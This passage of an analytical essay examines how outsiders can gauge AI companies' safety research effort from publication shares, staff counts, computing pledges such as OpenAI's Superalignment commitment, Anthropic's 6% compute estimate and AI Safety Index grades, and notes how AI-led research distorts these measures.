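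Trade secrets also make a published share harder to interpret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations over what outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had made a similar statement. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, said information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. These disputes are about outsiders' reports, but a company's own safety team would face the same overlap.

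OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it was sharing more safety research while the work was still in progress, partly through an Alignment Blog it had launched in December. Counting that blog would raise OpenAI's safety share in 2026 even if its researchers did the same work as the year before.

### Work that never becomes a paper

A publication rate covers only finished research that could have become a paper, and a lot of effort doesn't produce any. Capabilities staff spend much of their time on data, software and training runs, which result in a model. Safety staff build things too. For example, OpenAI runs a monitoring system that reviews its internal coding agents' full conversations, including their reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions. Such a system takes continuous work to run but adds at most one publication to a paper count.

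Projects also differ in size. Let k be the effort behind an average non-safety project divided by the effort behind an average safety project. The formula becomes

q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × a / b × k

If safety gets 10% of the effort, other projects are five times as large as safety projects, and both are published at the same rate, safety's published share is 36%. With the same difference in size and the mild difference in publication rates from the first example (80% for safety and 50% for other work), the share is 47%. Extreme secrecy alone also produced a 47% share, so an outsider who sees that figure can't tell the two cases apart.

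The value of k may not be above 1. Reports on new models can have hundreds of authors, but many capabilities papers describe a small trick that two people tested in a month, and some interpretability projects take a large team a year. Nobody has measured the average effort per paper at any of the four companies.

### Safety staff

Counting safety staff would be one way to gauge research effort without relying on what they publish. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, separating immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named its teams, but none gave staff numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai did, reporting ten or more people in a "Safety Center" that works on product safety.

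Z.ai has no publications in the institute's count of safety research, so its published safety share is zero, though it employs at least ten safety staff. Most of their work, such as preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers, might not count as research on extreme risks even if the company published it.

Outsiders mostly learn about staff at the larger companies when people leave. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more intelligent than people, had about 25 members left when the company disbanded it in May 2024 and reassigned them. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Such a list can't show how many people remained, because new hires usually don't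 make the news. Reassigned staff may also continue safety work on other teams.

The Future of Life Institute's count of OpenAI's safety publications rose sixfold in 2024, the year the company broke up its best-known safety team. Both can be true because papers often appear months after the work, and other OpenAI teams were also publishing. But someone using paper counts to track effort at OpenAI would have missed the disruption.

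### OpenAI's computing pledge

Experiments on large models need specialized chips, so computing is the other main part of research effort. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to that amount. Leaders repeatedly turned down its requests, including those for spare capacity between the quarterly budgets. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

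OpenAI disputed part of this in 2024, writing that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that the company was still keeping it. Whether it was depends on what counts as safety work, because 20% is a much easier target if training on human feedback counts.

The promise was also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, even the 1–2% reported by the New Yorker would not have broken the promise in the first year.

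On any reading, the pledge referred to the computing that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on computing triples annually. The table shows the promised amount as a share of the computing capacity OpenAI would have had each year if that capacity had grown at the same rate.

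| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could have kept its pledge and still used less than 1% of its computing for this work by the fourth year. A pledge is weak evidence of effort unless the company says what total the percentage refers to and reports how much computing it used.

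In December 2023 the team released a well-known paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. A count of publications includes that paper but does not reflect the experiments that were never run.

### Anthropic's estimate for one week

Anthropic has published the most direct figure so far. Safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development during July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they divide their computing, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it.

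That is low for a company with Anthropic's reputation, and it allows a rough check on the inference from papers. Nobody has a reliable safety share for Anthropic's publications, but suppose it is one half. With 6% of the effort going to safety, a/b × k would have to be about 16, meaning that safety work would yield about 16 times as many publications as other work for the same amount of computing. A publication rate four times as high and projects a quarter of the size would be enough, so this is less strange than it sounds.

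Research effort includes people as well as computing, and safety research may need less computing per person. If safety researchers were 20% of a company's research staff and used 6% of its computing, each would use about a quarter as much as a colleague in another area. Both 20% of staff and 6% of computing would be correct measures of the company's safety effort.

A single week is also a short time to measure, because large training runs use a great deal of computing and then end. If one such run accounted for half of the non-safety computing that week, the safety share would have been 11% without it. Anthropic also decided itself which work counted as safety work. It plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams so that they can monitor such figures.

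A share of computing, like a share of papers, depends on the total it is measured against. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that splits its computing between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Anthropic's 6% excludes computing used for customers. If customers used half of the company's computing, safety's share of the total would be 3%. Gan also cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research. Such a rule would make companies report safety's share, but it would also give them a reason to label more work as safety.

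The amount of safety research can grow even as its share falls. Estimates by You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about 92 times as much at an annual rate. If research took the same fraction of this spending in both years, and safety's share of research fell from 50% to 6%, Anthropic would still be spending about 11 times as much on computing for safety as before. Readers can use the share to judge the company's priorities, but they need the amount to judge how much safety research the world is getting.

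### Grades in the AI Safety Index

In the existential safety section of the *AI Safety Index*, reviewers grade each company on its strategy, its monitoring of models used internally and its support for outside researchers, as well as its published safety research.

| | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Existential safety grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D |
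| OpenAI | 28 | D+ |
| Meta | 9 | F |

The grades aren't an independent check on the paper counts, because they are partly based on the same research. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three leading companies, which scored above the others only because of their research records and their support for outsiders. The counts don't fully determine the grades, though, since OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind with 12 fewer publications.

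The indicator for outside support does add information, because it covers money that may never lead to a company paper. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. The institute found no comparable program at Meta.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and that, because it relies on public information, it is hard to tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little. Paper counts have the same weakness, so a secretive company with a large safety program would do badly in both the institute's assessment and a paper count.

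### Research done by AI

Until recently, a paper at least implied that people had spent weeks or months on it, but that is now less certain. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise the work, but the staff time behind a typical result has probably fallen.

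AI assistance weakens the link between papers and staff time, but it distorts the safety share only if it helps one kind of research more than another. If AI halved the work behind every paper, the ratio k would stay the same. The effect may be uneven, because AI agents do best on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as building a benchmark or running many variants of an experiment, and some safety topics have more of these tasks than others. Suppose a company publishes ten safety papers and 40 others a year, and AI doubles the output of the safety teams alone. The safety share would rise from 20% to 33% with the same staff.

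AI also makes papers easier to write. Gan, an economist who wrote the paper on allocating computing alone, used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. This help removes the most mundane reason Delaney and colleagues give for leaving safety work unpublished, but it doesn't reduce the fear of helping competitors, which is the main reason for holding back capabilities work. So the fraction of safety work that gets published (a) should rise more than the fraction of capabilities work that does (b). If safety gets 10% of the effort and b stays at 20%, raising a from 60% to 80% increases safety's share of published work from 25% to 31%.

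Safety papers show no sign of a surge yet. In the Future of Life Institute's list, Anthropic published at about the same pace in early 2026 as in 2025. But the list ends before the summer, when Claude's role in Anthropic's research was growing quickly.

Weighting papers by the number of authors, which Finke suggested as a better measure of effort, will work less well as AI takes over more of the research. Computing should become a better measure, because all of an AI agent's work uses computing, unlike a person's. In the July week that Anthropic measured, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research computing, twice as much as safety. The company did not say how much of that AI-driven work was about safety.
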